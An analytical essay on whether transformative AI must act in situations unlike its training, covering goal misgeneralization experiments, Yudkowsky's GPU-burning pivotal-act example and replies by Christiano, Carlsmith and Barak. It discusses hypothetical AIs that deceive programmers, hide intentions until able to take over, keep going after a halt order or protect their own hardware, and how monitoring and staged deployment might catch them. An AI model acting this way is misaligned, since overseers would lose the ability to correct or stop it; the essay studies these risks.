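# Whether transformative AI must act in a world unlike the one it was trained on

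## The argument and four questions that test it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes science, the economy or security on the scale of an industrial revolution. People who study its risks often argue that an AI learns its skills and goals from the situations it meets in training, but that an AI powerful enough to transform the world will, through its own success, face situations no developer could have included in training. Its learned goals may then lead it to act in ways nobody intended, while it remains highly capable. Other researchers think this argument is too hasty, because people can break transformative work into small supervised steps, most of which are much like things the AI has done before.

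Both sides make claims about what transformative work requires. Judging those claims takes a few ideas from machine learning that are simple enough to state exactly.

### What a model learns from

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In supervised learning, the simplest kind of training, developers give the model an input, compute a penalty based on how far its output is from the correct response, and adjust the values to reduce that penalty. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward rather than a correct response, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Both methods correct the model only in situations that come up during training, and mostly in those that come up often. The training distribution is the range of these situations and how often each occurs.

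A model that does well on average over its training distribution will very probably do well on new situations from the same distribution. Developers often assume that the situations a model meets in use will come from that distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption and points out that it routinely fails for vehicles and robots working in open environments. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an AI was trained on and those it meets in use. A situation is out of distribution if training covered it hardly or not at all.

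There are two basic kinds of shift. A distribution over pairs of an input *x* and its right response *y* has two parts: p(*x*), how often each input turns up, and p(*y*|*x*), how likely each response is to be right for that input. In a covariate shift, p(*x*) changes while p(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The images are darker, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. In a concept shift, p(*y*|*x*) changes while p(*x*) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two newspapers in different places that receive the same stream of articles but count different ones as local news.

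Both can affect a single system. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the controller receives counts that were rare in training. A familiar count may also be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes, so the best setting of the lights can change even when the input is the same.

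This division fails in the case that matters most for transformative AI, when an input never occurred in training. The training data then leave p(*y*|*x*) undetermined for that input, and Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values there. They instead pair each new input with nearby training inputs and compare the right responses across each pair, which gives a bound on the model's error in the new setting. The bound assumes that the model's output changes gradually with its input, and it loosens as the new inputs get further from the training inputs. It therefore offers some assurance about a street at night, but less about a world in the middle of an industrial revolution, where even the nearest training inputs may be far from the new ones.

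### CoinRun

Misreading a dark photograph is a failure of skill, but the argument about transformative AI concerns goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated that goals can fail while skills remain intact.

Researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generated 100,000 different levels for training, and in every one the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent dodged enemies as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

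The reward rule stayed the same, and only the coins' locations changed. The change exposed an ambiguity in training, where "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical scores on all 100,000 levels. "Go right" was a proxy goal, meaning one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. The result was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI competently pursues a proxy goal once conditions change.

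To test whether the agent's goal was to go right or to go to the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Oddly, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, and neither proxy was the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it at test time, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication from DeepMind, got a similar result with agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. They learned to collect it wherever it appeared. Varying the platforms and enemies across 100,000 levels had not corrected the agent's goal, but a little variation in the coin's position helped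 a great deal. Training has to vary the features that make the two goals call for different actions.

Sometimes training does not even determine which goal is right. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was an error depends on what the designers intended, which the training reward did not specify.

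The distinction between failing goals and failing skills matters in practice because an agent that loses its skills in an unfamiliar environment mostly flounders, whereas one that keeps them can do a lot in pursuit of the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedy, a better model of how the world works, may make things worse, because an AI whose standard for judging outcomes is systematically off can then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

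In 2023 it was not obvious that any of this applied beyond a cartoon game. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the known examples of goal misgeneralization sparse, open to interpretation and not in themselves harmful. More evidence has since appeared. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek coloured shapes, some in one stage and some in two, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations, many of them new to it. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, yet a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even where the second stage no longer rewarded them. This is relevant to current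 AI models, which developers also train in successive stages.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every item in the training set was true, but the models learned to choose answers by position. All of these examples are laboratory constructions in which someone arranged for a proxy to exist, so they show that the mechanism is real but not how often it arises when nobody arranges it.

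### A shift has to separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns the lesson of CoinRun into a definition. Given an intended goal and a proxy goal, it distinguishes two kinds of situation. In a non-distinguishing situation, every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. In a distinguishing situation, at least one best way of pursuing the proxy gives up more than some amount C of the intended reward. A share α of training situations and a share β of deployment situations are distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing. When α is smaller than β, the paper calls the change from training to deployment a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. A shorter name is a separating shift, meaning one under which the two goals call for different actions. The worrying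 case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

For example, a mouse might earn 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze. In 990 of 1,000 training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so α is 0.01. In use, the cheese is somewhere else in 900 of 1,000 mazes, so β is 0.9. If it never comes across cheese on the way, a mouse that always heads for the corner averages 0.99 in training and 0.10 in use. A mouse that seeks cheese but gets lost in one maze out of a hundred also averages 0.99 in training, so developers can't tell the two mice apart by their average training scores.

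Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general statement. Because training is never perfect, they assume it can stop at any behaviour whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, then some behaviour that meets this standard pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best intended reward by more than β times C. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but whether it occurs in a particular system depends on which goal that system learns more easily.

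In their experiments it did happen, and the threshold varied. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in two of three maze games kept pursuing the proxy until roughly 10% of training levels were distinguishing, while in the third about 1% was enough to stop them. The researchers also tried an adversarial method, in which a program searches for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned and trains it on those. This usually lowered the threshold, because an agent with the wrong goal does worst on the levels that expose it. The method assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that developers can train in distinguishing situations once they have found them and that the reward is trustworthy there, and both conditions are easy to meet with a maze generator.

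Novelty alone therefore does not endanger an AI's values. If CoinRun had new scenery, new monsters and levels twice as long, but the coin stayed at the right-hand end, an agent that had learned to go right would still collect the coin whenever it survived to the end of the level. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) made the related point that a shift need not cause trouble if it is small in the areas relevant to the task.

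Even a small shift can cause a model to fail. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prepared a small language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled "A" and refused those labelled "B", and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the "A" questions alone then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but lowered accuracy on the "B" questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The researchers planted this failure, so the result is little evidence of how common such failures are, but it does show that one word can be a separating shift. The 2019 paper raised concerns about a natural version, in which an AI that behaves well only while its developers can still modify it might look for very subtle signs that they no longer can. Keeping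 conditions familiar offers little protection against such an AI.

### Four premises

With these pieces in hand, the argument that transformative AI must put its learned values at risk can be set out in four steps.

1. The task changes the world greatly.
2. The AI has to act amid that change.
3. The new situations separate the intended goal from a proxy goal the AI may have learned.
4. Nobody can correct the resulting errors before they do irreversible harm.

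If all four hold for some task, then whoever assigns that task is relying on goals that training could not have tested. The AI may still have learned the right goal. Each step needs its own support, because evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this for arguments about AI catastrophe generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

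A transformative AI may finish its work before the world changes. So even if its task changes the world by definition, the AI may never have to act in the changed world. Fritz Haber, for example, developed his method of making ammonia from air in an ordinary laboratory, and the method went on to feed billions of people.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* gives the most direct reason to think that an AI cannot avoid distribution shift just by working in a quiet laboratory. It argues that novel science necessarily requires an AI to learn new facts and skills, and that these changes in the AI cause dangerous distribution shifts even if the world outside stays the same. This is a good point, and it means that "amid that change" has to cover changes inside the AI. But it shows only that a shift occurs. Learning a new fact about proteins is like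 encountering new scenery in CoinRun, unless the fact opens up a choice where the intended goal and the proxy would lead to different actions.

Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about whether an AI's motivation will carry over to new situations. *Sharp left turn discourse*, an online review of one version of the dispute, summarises both positions. Optimists hold that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can apply it in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists ask whether the motivation is robust in the first place, or whether it will give way when the AI repeatedly revises its ideas and even its basic concepts. Good behaviour in training can't settle the question, because an AI that had learned a proxy for the intended motivation would behave just as well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a practical example. An AI trained on labels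 that are always correct may learn to predict the correct label, or it may learn to predict the label a human engineer would give. The two policies give the same answers until the AI meets something that fools the engineer, such as adversarial code.

The remaining claim is that errors will be beyond repair. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* offers the clearest account of why they might be. Carlsmith uses "dangerous input" for a situation that gives an AI a real option to do irreversible, catastrophic harm. Developers cannot safely test what an AI does with such an option, because the test itself could cause the harm. They have to get good behaviour there by training and testing in other situations, and if the AI seizes control they cannot try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Some of the relevant situations cannot be created today even when they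 would be harmless, such as a world in which someone has really invented nanotechnology. For these, developers have no obvious counterpart to the 2% of odd levels that fixed CoinRun.

Carlsmith does not think this makes the problem hopeless. People can be confident that a good friend would not commit murder, even if they have never given the friend the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon on the first try. For any particular task, an AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes narrowing the same gap from the training side, by adding the kinds of decisions in which a language model's goals could conflict. One sample tests what the model does when someone argues persuasively that being harmless requires it to escape its developer's control. This applies the CoinRun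 remedy to language models. However, a model that can tell a written scenario from the real situation may behave differently in each.

### Two meanings of "necessarily"

People who say that transformative AI will necessarily face situations unlike those it was trained on may mean either of two things, and different evidence bears on each.

On the strong reading, the claim covers every transformative task, however people go about it. This makes it easy to refute, because it takes only one sufficiently important task, with one feasible way of doing it, for which some premise fails. The claim in the essay on fundamental advances that novel science *necessarily* changes the AI that does it leans toward this reading.

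On the weak reading, the claim covers the tasks people will actually choose and the methods they will actually use while competing with one another. A safe method that exists on paper does not refute this claim, because it may go unused if it takes three times as long as the method a rival is using. Sienicki and Sienicki list competitive deployment as a separate route to disaster, alongside misaligned AI and deliberate misuse, and they trace such routes to unsafe deployment choices and failures of coordination. Support for the weak reading therefore has to come from how companies and governments behave, not from a theorem about mazes. But if competition is what makes the dangerous method unavoidable, the claim no longer describes a law of nature, and rules or agreements that change the competition can make the method avoidable again.

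It is easy to slip from one claim to the other. For example, someone arguing for the strong claim might answer a counterexample with "but nobody will do it that way", which may be true but is a different claim.

### The four questions

Each premise becomes a question that one can put to a concrete task.

1. **How much must the world change?** The strong reading calls for the least disruptive method that would still do the job. The weak reading calls for the method people are likely to use. When the two differ, the gap between them is a measure of what competition adds.

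2. **How much of that change reaches the AI while it works?** Changes that arrive after the AI has finished do not count. Changes in what the AI knows and can do count, and so does auto-induced distribution shift, the term *AI Alignment* (2023) uses for a change in an AI's inputs that its own outputs cause.

3. **Does the change separate goals?** A serious "yes" names a proxy that training could plausibly have produced and a situation in which it recommends something different from the intended goal. "The situation is unprecedented" does not answer the question.

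4. **Can people check and stop in time?** This depends on how quickly an error shows, how quickly it does damage, and whether anyone can undo the damage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that over a long run of actions even a small difference between the learned and the intended goal can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Checking each step as it comes is an obvious precaution, and there is good evidence, mostly from mathematics, that it catches faulty steps. There is not yet comparable evidence that it catches an AI whose every step is sound and whose destination is wrong. The other main precaution is staged deployment, which *Safety Cases* (2024) describes as widening an AI's use so gradually that no step is an extreme distribution shift. It works only where the task comes in steps and the early ones reveal something about the later ones.

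## An AI built to disable the world's AI chips

The best-known example in this debate, and the one that most favours the pessimists, is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Destroying them all would stop every competitor at once. The example comes from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI. The essay is a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky uses the example to convey how powerful an AI would have to be before it could do anything about that danger.

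Yudkowsky does not propose doing this. He uses the example to indicate roughly how much power an AI would need, and it is a mild overestimate. The nanomachines would have to find chips throughout a very complicated world, which Yudkowsky thinks would make them needlessly hard to align. People in politics are unwilling to discuss the acts that might work, so the essay uses one that its author can readily disown. The example is still worth examining because it is specific, while most accounts of what a transformative AI would do are too vague for anyone to work out what the AI would encounter.

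### Why the act has to be so large

Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, *AGI Ruin* supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Yudkowsky compares building only a weak, harmless AI to building a sponge, which is also harmless but does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. On this argument, the leader needs to carry out a pivotal act, one large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI, while very few developers have AGI.

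Yudkowsky thinks no weak AI could perform such an act, because if an easy act were sufficient, people could carry it out today. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI would have to find ways of acting on the world that its makers could not have found, and an AI that can overcome competent people who resist it can probably overcome its makers too. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while someone actively maintains the conditions that prevent a meltdown.

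The fact that people cannot do this now doesn't mean that only a dangerous AI could do it. People leave many things undone because the work would take too long or cost too much, and an AI could do those things by being fast and cheap. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects AI to transform the world for this reason well before it needs a superhuman understanding of most things. But a leader who relies on speed and low cost has to beat rivals who may soon have fast, cheap AIs too.

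In 2021 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI might write the plan and leave people to carry it out. The idea came up again late that year in a discussion between Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that if a plan is strong enough to save the world, the danger lies in the plan itself, whoever carries it out. Instructions for building nanomachinery might run to megabytes and direct tiny manipulators to place trillions of atoms, and nobody could check what every atom was for. Shah conceded that the precaution would not solve the problem, but he thought it would raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, because a disastrous plan would have to be too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it led. He thought there was a real chance that a pivotal act would take less intelligence than that.

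### From safe training to a dangerous act

Suppose a developer accepts all this and sets out to train an AI for a pivotal act. Training works by correcting failures, and a failure by an AI this powerful could kill the people doing the correcting. So the developer has to train it at a level of capability where failures do no great harm. The training tasks also have to use few resources and be easy to repeat. No developer has the resources for a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and none could make a thousand attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice the early ones. The AI therefore learns on safe, repeatable tasks and then acts where failures are dangerous and attempts are hard to repeat. It can't do the job unless its skills carry over to these new conditions, and it may kill everyone if they do but its good behaviour does not.

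*AGI Ruin* gives two reasons to expect this gap to be wide. First, higher intelligence is itself a distribution shift. It gives an AI new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking, so a problem that developers fixed at a lower level may come back. Second, some problems may not appear while the AI is still safe to work with. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that deliberately deceives its programmers by looking better behaved than it is. If this problem appears about as early as is typical, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still work when the real problems appear.

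Yudkowsky uses "the first critical try" to mean the first time an AI operates at a level where misaligned behaviour would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. He thinks nearly all of the danger lies in this first try. In his view, people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He sets a low standard for success, and would accept an AI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

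### What the chip-burner would run into

The example meets all four premises of the general argument. The AI would change the world enormously, since every large computing centre would stop working. Most of that change would also affect the AI before it finished the task. Once the first chips burned, companies would hide the rest and governments would defend them, perhaps by attacking the machines destroying the chips or the people who sent those machines. The AI would therefore spend most of the task in a situation that its own early actions had created.

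The essay does not name a proxy goal for the chip-burner, but one possibility is that the AI cares only about finishing its task. In training, the developers can always switch the AI off, so resisting would achieve nothing, and an AI with this goal would behave much like one that also accepts being stopped. But suppose the operators order a halt after the machines have been released and half the chips destroyed. An AI that accepts being stopped would comply, while one that cares only about the task would have every reason to continue. If the AI itself runs on GPUs, completing the task also means destroying its own hardware, and an AI that had learned to value its own operation might make an exception. Training would contain few or no such cases, and the task makes them likely, so this is a separating shift.

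Checking the AI's work would be very hard. *AGI Ruin* argues that a pivotal plan has to exploit facts that people do not know, because otherwise they could have made the plan themselves. Showing them the plan in advance may therefore not help much. A thirteenth-century engineer could study a correct drawing of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air would come out of it. Stopping halfway would be possible in principle, but angry governments would still have half of the world's chips and a clear idea of who had destroyed the rest.

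Most of these difficulties arise because the task has opponents. A careful developer would like to disable the chips in one town, study the result for a year and then move on to the next, but doing so would alert all the others. The task has to come as a surprise, so people can't rehearse it or carry it out in stages. Few useful tasks are like this. A new treatment for a disease, for example, can be tested in a clinical trial without alerting an opponent.

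### Christiano's replies

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, disputes several parts of the argument, though he warns in the essay that he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them. Most basically, he rejects the claim that someone must perform a pivotal act. He argues that aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI might do. They could also use up the "free energy", meaning the opportunities an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. None of these measures has to be decisive on its own. Christiano also thinks the pivotal-act plan is politically unwise, because a company that could burn every GPU could also dictate terms to every government, and governments would treat it as a threat to their existence.

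This reply sets a lower standard than Yudkowsky does. Christiano wants to reduce the risk greatly, whereas a pivotal act is supposed to stop every dangerous project, and Yudkowsky thinks one remaining project is enough to kill everyone. They disagree about how well a world full of aligned AIs could defend itself against an unaligned one, and about how far behind them the unaligned one would be. Neither essay contains much evidence on these questions. But if Yudkowsky is claiming that only a pivotal act could work, the burden of proof is on him, since he would have to rule out every combination of smaller measures.

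Christiano also rejects the idea that an AI must jump from low intelligence in training to high intelligence in use. Developers can keep training it as its intelligence gradually rises, and no foreseeable way of building AI requires a jump. They would also get some warning. Training rewards impressive results, so it selects against AIs that hide their abilities, and some AI will have done something slightly less impressive before any AI can build nanotechnology. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence itself brings a drastic shift. It is a weaker answer to the shift in opportunities, because training at every level of intelligence still cannot include the experience of being able to overpower everyone.

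Christiano responds to the point about a million failed attempts at nanotechnology by describing a different way to do large projects. Developers would train AIs on small tasks with short feedback loops, then combine their abilities in big collaborations that involve many people at first and fewer over time. For a nanomachine, one AI might predict how a protein folds, another might design an experiment to test the prediction, and a third might look for mistakes in the results. Each would do work much like the tasks it had trained on.

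This would deal with most of the design work. It would not help much with releasing the machines, because a harmless release of a chip-burning swarm would reveal little about a real one. People also might not understand the finished design. Christiano points out that in practically every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky answers that a plan people can fully check is too weak to be pivotal. Both could be right. A project made of checkable parts would then be safer than the chip-burner but would accomplish less or take longer, and a rival might act before it was finished.

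The last disagreement is about learning before the first critical try. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on that try but argues that they can learn from earlier failures. In 2022, for example, researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, as well as standards for understanding a model's internals that they could not yet meet. *AGI Ruin* is closer to Christiano's view than he suggests, because it also accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two differ over how useful that information will be on the first critical try.

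Christiano has a reply to the worry that a deceptive AI would conceal all the later problems. If P(D) is the chance that researchers solve deception, and P(R|D) is the chance that they solve everything else once they have done so, then the chance of success is P(D) × P(R|D). Hidden problems are no reason to lower P(R|D), because they are no longer hidden once researchers have solved deception. Researchers can also start on deception early, with AIs too weak to be dangerous. The reply does not cover problems that stay hidden for other reasons. For example, an AI might sincerely intend to behave well and then change its mind when it gets a real chance to take over.

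Christiano also concedes points that make the piecemeal approach look less safe. He thinks powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world is more likely to become unrecognizable within years than decades, and it could take only months. Small steps help little if people have only a week to learn from each, and nothing about the technology guarantees a pause between model generations.

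Feedback may be weak too. People usually settle technical disputes by trying things and seeing what breaks. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. Christiano expects some of the biggest questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He also accepts that, beyond some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. Such an AI would keep behaving well throughout continuous training for the same reason.

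### Safe and dangerous inputs

The central difficulty of the first critical try is what Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". How hard this is depends on the job, because some jobs expose an AI to more dangerous inputs than others. An AI built to disable the world's AI chips commands machines that can reach any building on Earth, so almost every input it receives is dangerous. An AI that designs one component inside a closely monitored laboratory might receive very few dangerous inputs. Choosing a job with fewer dangerous inputs is therefore a safety measure, and the pivotal act is close to the worst choice.

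Carlsmith also distinguishes between giving an AI new options and increasing its abilities. Most people would worry more about giving a very kind person the chance to kill them and take their money if that person had just taken a new drug that greatly increased human intelligence. Developers should therefore try to raise an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, test the more capable AI there, and then widen its options. This gets harder as AIs improve, because even a long conversation may give an AI dangerous options if it is good enough at manipulating people.

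Carlsmith thinks an older picture of the problem is misleading. In that picture, developers shape the goals of a modest "seed" AI, and those goals have to survive while the AI improves itself until it is wildly superhuman. But if the seed AI behaves well enough to refuse to improve itself without permission, the process never starts, and nobody has to predict how it would have changed the AI's goals. If people do want a more capable successor, each generation only has to help with the next.

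Developers can also practise on other shifts. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do its tasks much better by pressing a button for more computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, but they never let it talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether it will press the button when it first meets a Dolphins fan, they can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of its training, then introduce each group and see how it behaves. If it leaves the button alone each time and is not trying to mislead anyone, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. The method works because fans of different teams are much alike. Carlsmith admits that getting real power for the first time may not resemble any shift that people can safely practise.

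### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They now call the two sides of the gap Before and After. Before, an AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. This version of the argument does not need a pivotal act. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describe the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. The gap appears as soon as an AI or group of AIs could take over, whatever job people had given it.

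The book's online material compares this to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching, and they could still beat him up or refuse to hand over the job. His good conduct there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers might instead try to read an AI's mind or convince it that a fake opportunity was real, but they would then depend on a theory of how its mind works that nobody had tested when the opportunity was real.

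Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, objects that this division is too sharp. AI abilities have grown continuously, though exponentially, and people with AI help meanwhile get better at defending themselves. Many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last, will work first as interns, later as managers and perhaps eventually as mayors. For the book's scenario to happen, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak, who works on alignment, expects increasingly large failures long before any AI could kill everyone.

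One commenter on Barak's post replied that even if the move from Before to After is gradual, good behaviour still has to carry over. That is true, but it does not show that this will be difficult. Another commenter observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A third raised a more damaging objection. Suppose AIs above some level of ability X can reliably hide their intentions, and AIs can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. They will not detect a deceptive AI at any step between the two levels, however many small steps there are. Barak doubts that an AI would wait for a successor several generations later to act. He may be right, but this is a claim about the motives of AIs and does not follow from continuous progress.

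Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), answers the book more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, just because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith accepts that dangerous inputs must differ in some way from safe ones, but sees no reason why the difference has to be large. If people can find reliable ways to judge an AI's work, they can keep training it on the same tasks it performs in use. In the limiting case, they review a random sample of its work and the AI can't tell which pieces they will review, so a dangerous input differs from a training input only in that nobody is checking. This would suit an AI that writes software all day, but it could not work for an AI built to disable the world's AI chips, because that task has no stream of routine examples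 to sample from.

Carlsmith also denies that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. An image classifier whose idea of a cat differs from ours can still recognize most cats, including unfamiliar ones, but it might do much worse if asked to produce the most cat-like image possible. Refusing to seize power is more like recognizing cats, because the AI only has to tell seriously bad options from acceptable ones. Pursuing a long-term outcome as hard as possible is more like producing the most cat-like image, where a small error can ruin the result.

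Useful AIs will have to pursue some difficult outcomes, and an AI that does so may find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and notes that it gets worse as the AI gains more routes to power. The chip-burner would have a great many such routes. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI developer Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

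### What dividing the task changes

Several of the alarming conclusions in *AGI Ruin* depend on the assumption that an AI must stop dangerous projects in a single action. The AI would have to surprise capable opponents, so it would have to act far outside its training, on a plan that nobody can check or rehearse. If people can stop these projects more slowly and openly, most of this no longer follows.

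Yudkowsky and Soares themselves now recommend a way to prevent a catastrophe that doesn't need a superhuman AI. Their book, as *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes it, calls for an immediate and verifiable worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, with international treaties and monitored consolidation of computing hardware. Governments could carry this out, and it would have roughly the same effect on rival developers as burning their chips. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also treats a pivotal act as one way to pause AI development and leaves room for others. So if a treaty would work, the strong claim that preventing a catastrophe requires an AI to act far from its training is false.

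The weak claim is harder to dismiss. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that an agreement among powerful actors only postpones the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Christiano agrees that such coordination has often failed even when the stakes were clearer. If governments will not act, somebody may still attempt the leap. But the leap would then be unavoidable mainly because of politics, not because of the limits of machine learning.

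Dividing the task into smaller ones does not remove the problem of the dangerous input. An AI may still at some point have its first real chance to take control, perhaps without anyone noticing, whether it does one enormous task or a thousand small ones. Carlsmith adds that getting this right once is not enough, because each later move to new dangerous inputs must also go right on the first try. Succeeding the first time is useful evidence, though, and an AI that is both powerful and safe can help with the next move.

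Suppose people replace one big leap that carries a 30% risk of irreversible disaster with ten smaller steps whose risks are independent. The ten steps are safer overall only if each carries a risk below about 3.5%. At 5% each, the total risk is 40%. Smaller steps might be safer simply because each gives the AI fewer dangerous options. Otherwise, people have to learn something at each step that lowers the risk of the next, which takes time and failures they can see. A commenter on *The Problem*, another online statement of the pessimists' case, points out that if AIs roughly as good as humans exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the final leap will happen in a very different world from ours. A reviewer of the book in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled.

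## An AI asked to cure cancer

An AI trying to cure cancer would face hardly any of the opponents who make the chip-burner's task so difficult. If it still has to act far from its training, the research itself is the reason.

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett think transformative AI must act in a world unlike the one it was trained on. Their 2024 essay *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* is about AIs that do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and curing cancer is one of its main examples. They expect the important shift to happen inside the AI as it learns.

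Gillen and Barnett's argument starts from how people would state the task. Nobody knows which steps lead to a cure, so people can only describe the result they want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell from a patient's body and does no other harm. The AI has to work out the steps, and it will run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. It can't have memorized an answer to each one, so it must be able to find another route to the same result when the first is blocked. Gillen and Barnett conclude that any AI able to do the job will behave roughly as if it is pursuing outcomes. They don't say this of every useful AI. One that writes fairly simple code, for example, can be both valuable and safe, but they think it could not greatly speed up research.

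### What it would have to learn

Some facts the AI needs are in no training set because nobody has discovered them yet. Gillen and Barnett give the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out how nerve cells produce electrical signals. Nobody could have planned their experiment until someone had observed that some squid have axons (the fibres that carry those signals) big enough to put electrodes inside.

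New skills come about in the same way. Scientists on the Manhattan Project needed to estimate quantities that were too hard to calculate directly, so they invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling. An AI trained the year before could not have learned these methods from its training data.

Gillen and Barnett expect that the AI will mostly decide for itself what to learn next. To make this decision well, a person would have to understand the scientific problem and know which of the necessary skills the AI lacks. The value of a skill is often clear only to people who already have it, which is why it is hard to explain to students what mathematics is for. The AI could tell people what to train it on, but if they agree without understanding its reasons, it is still directing its own learning, or "using the human as a puppet". They could at least refuse to teach it anything obviously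 harmful.

### How learning could change its behaviour

Learning a fact about squid doesn't change what the AI does when its goals are at stake, but Gillen and Barnett describe several ways in which other learning could. In each, the AI behaves well in training for a reason that later stops applying.

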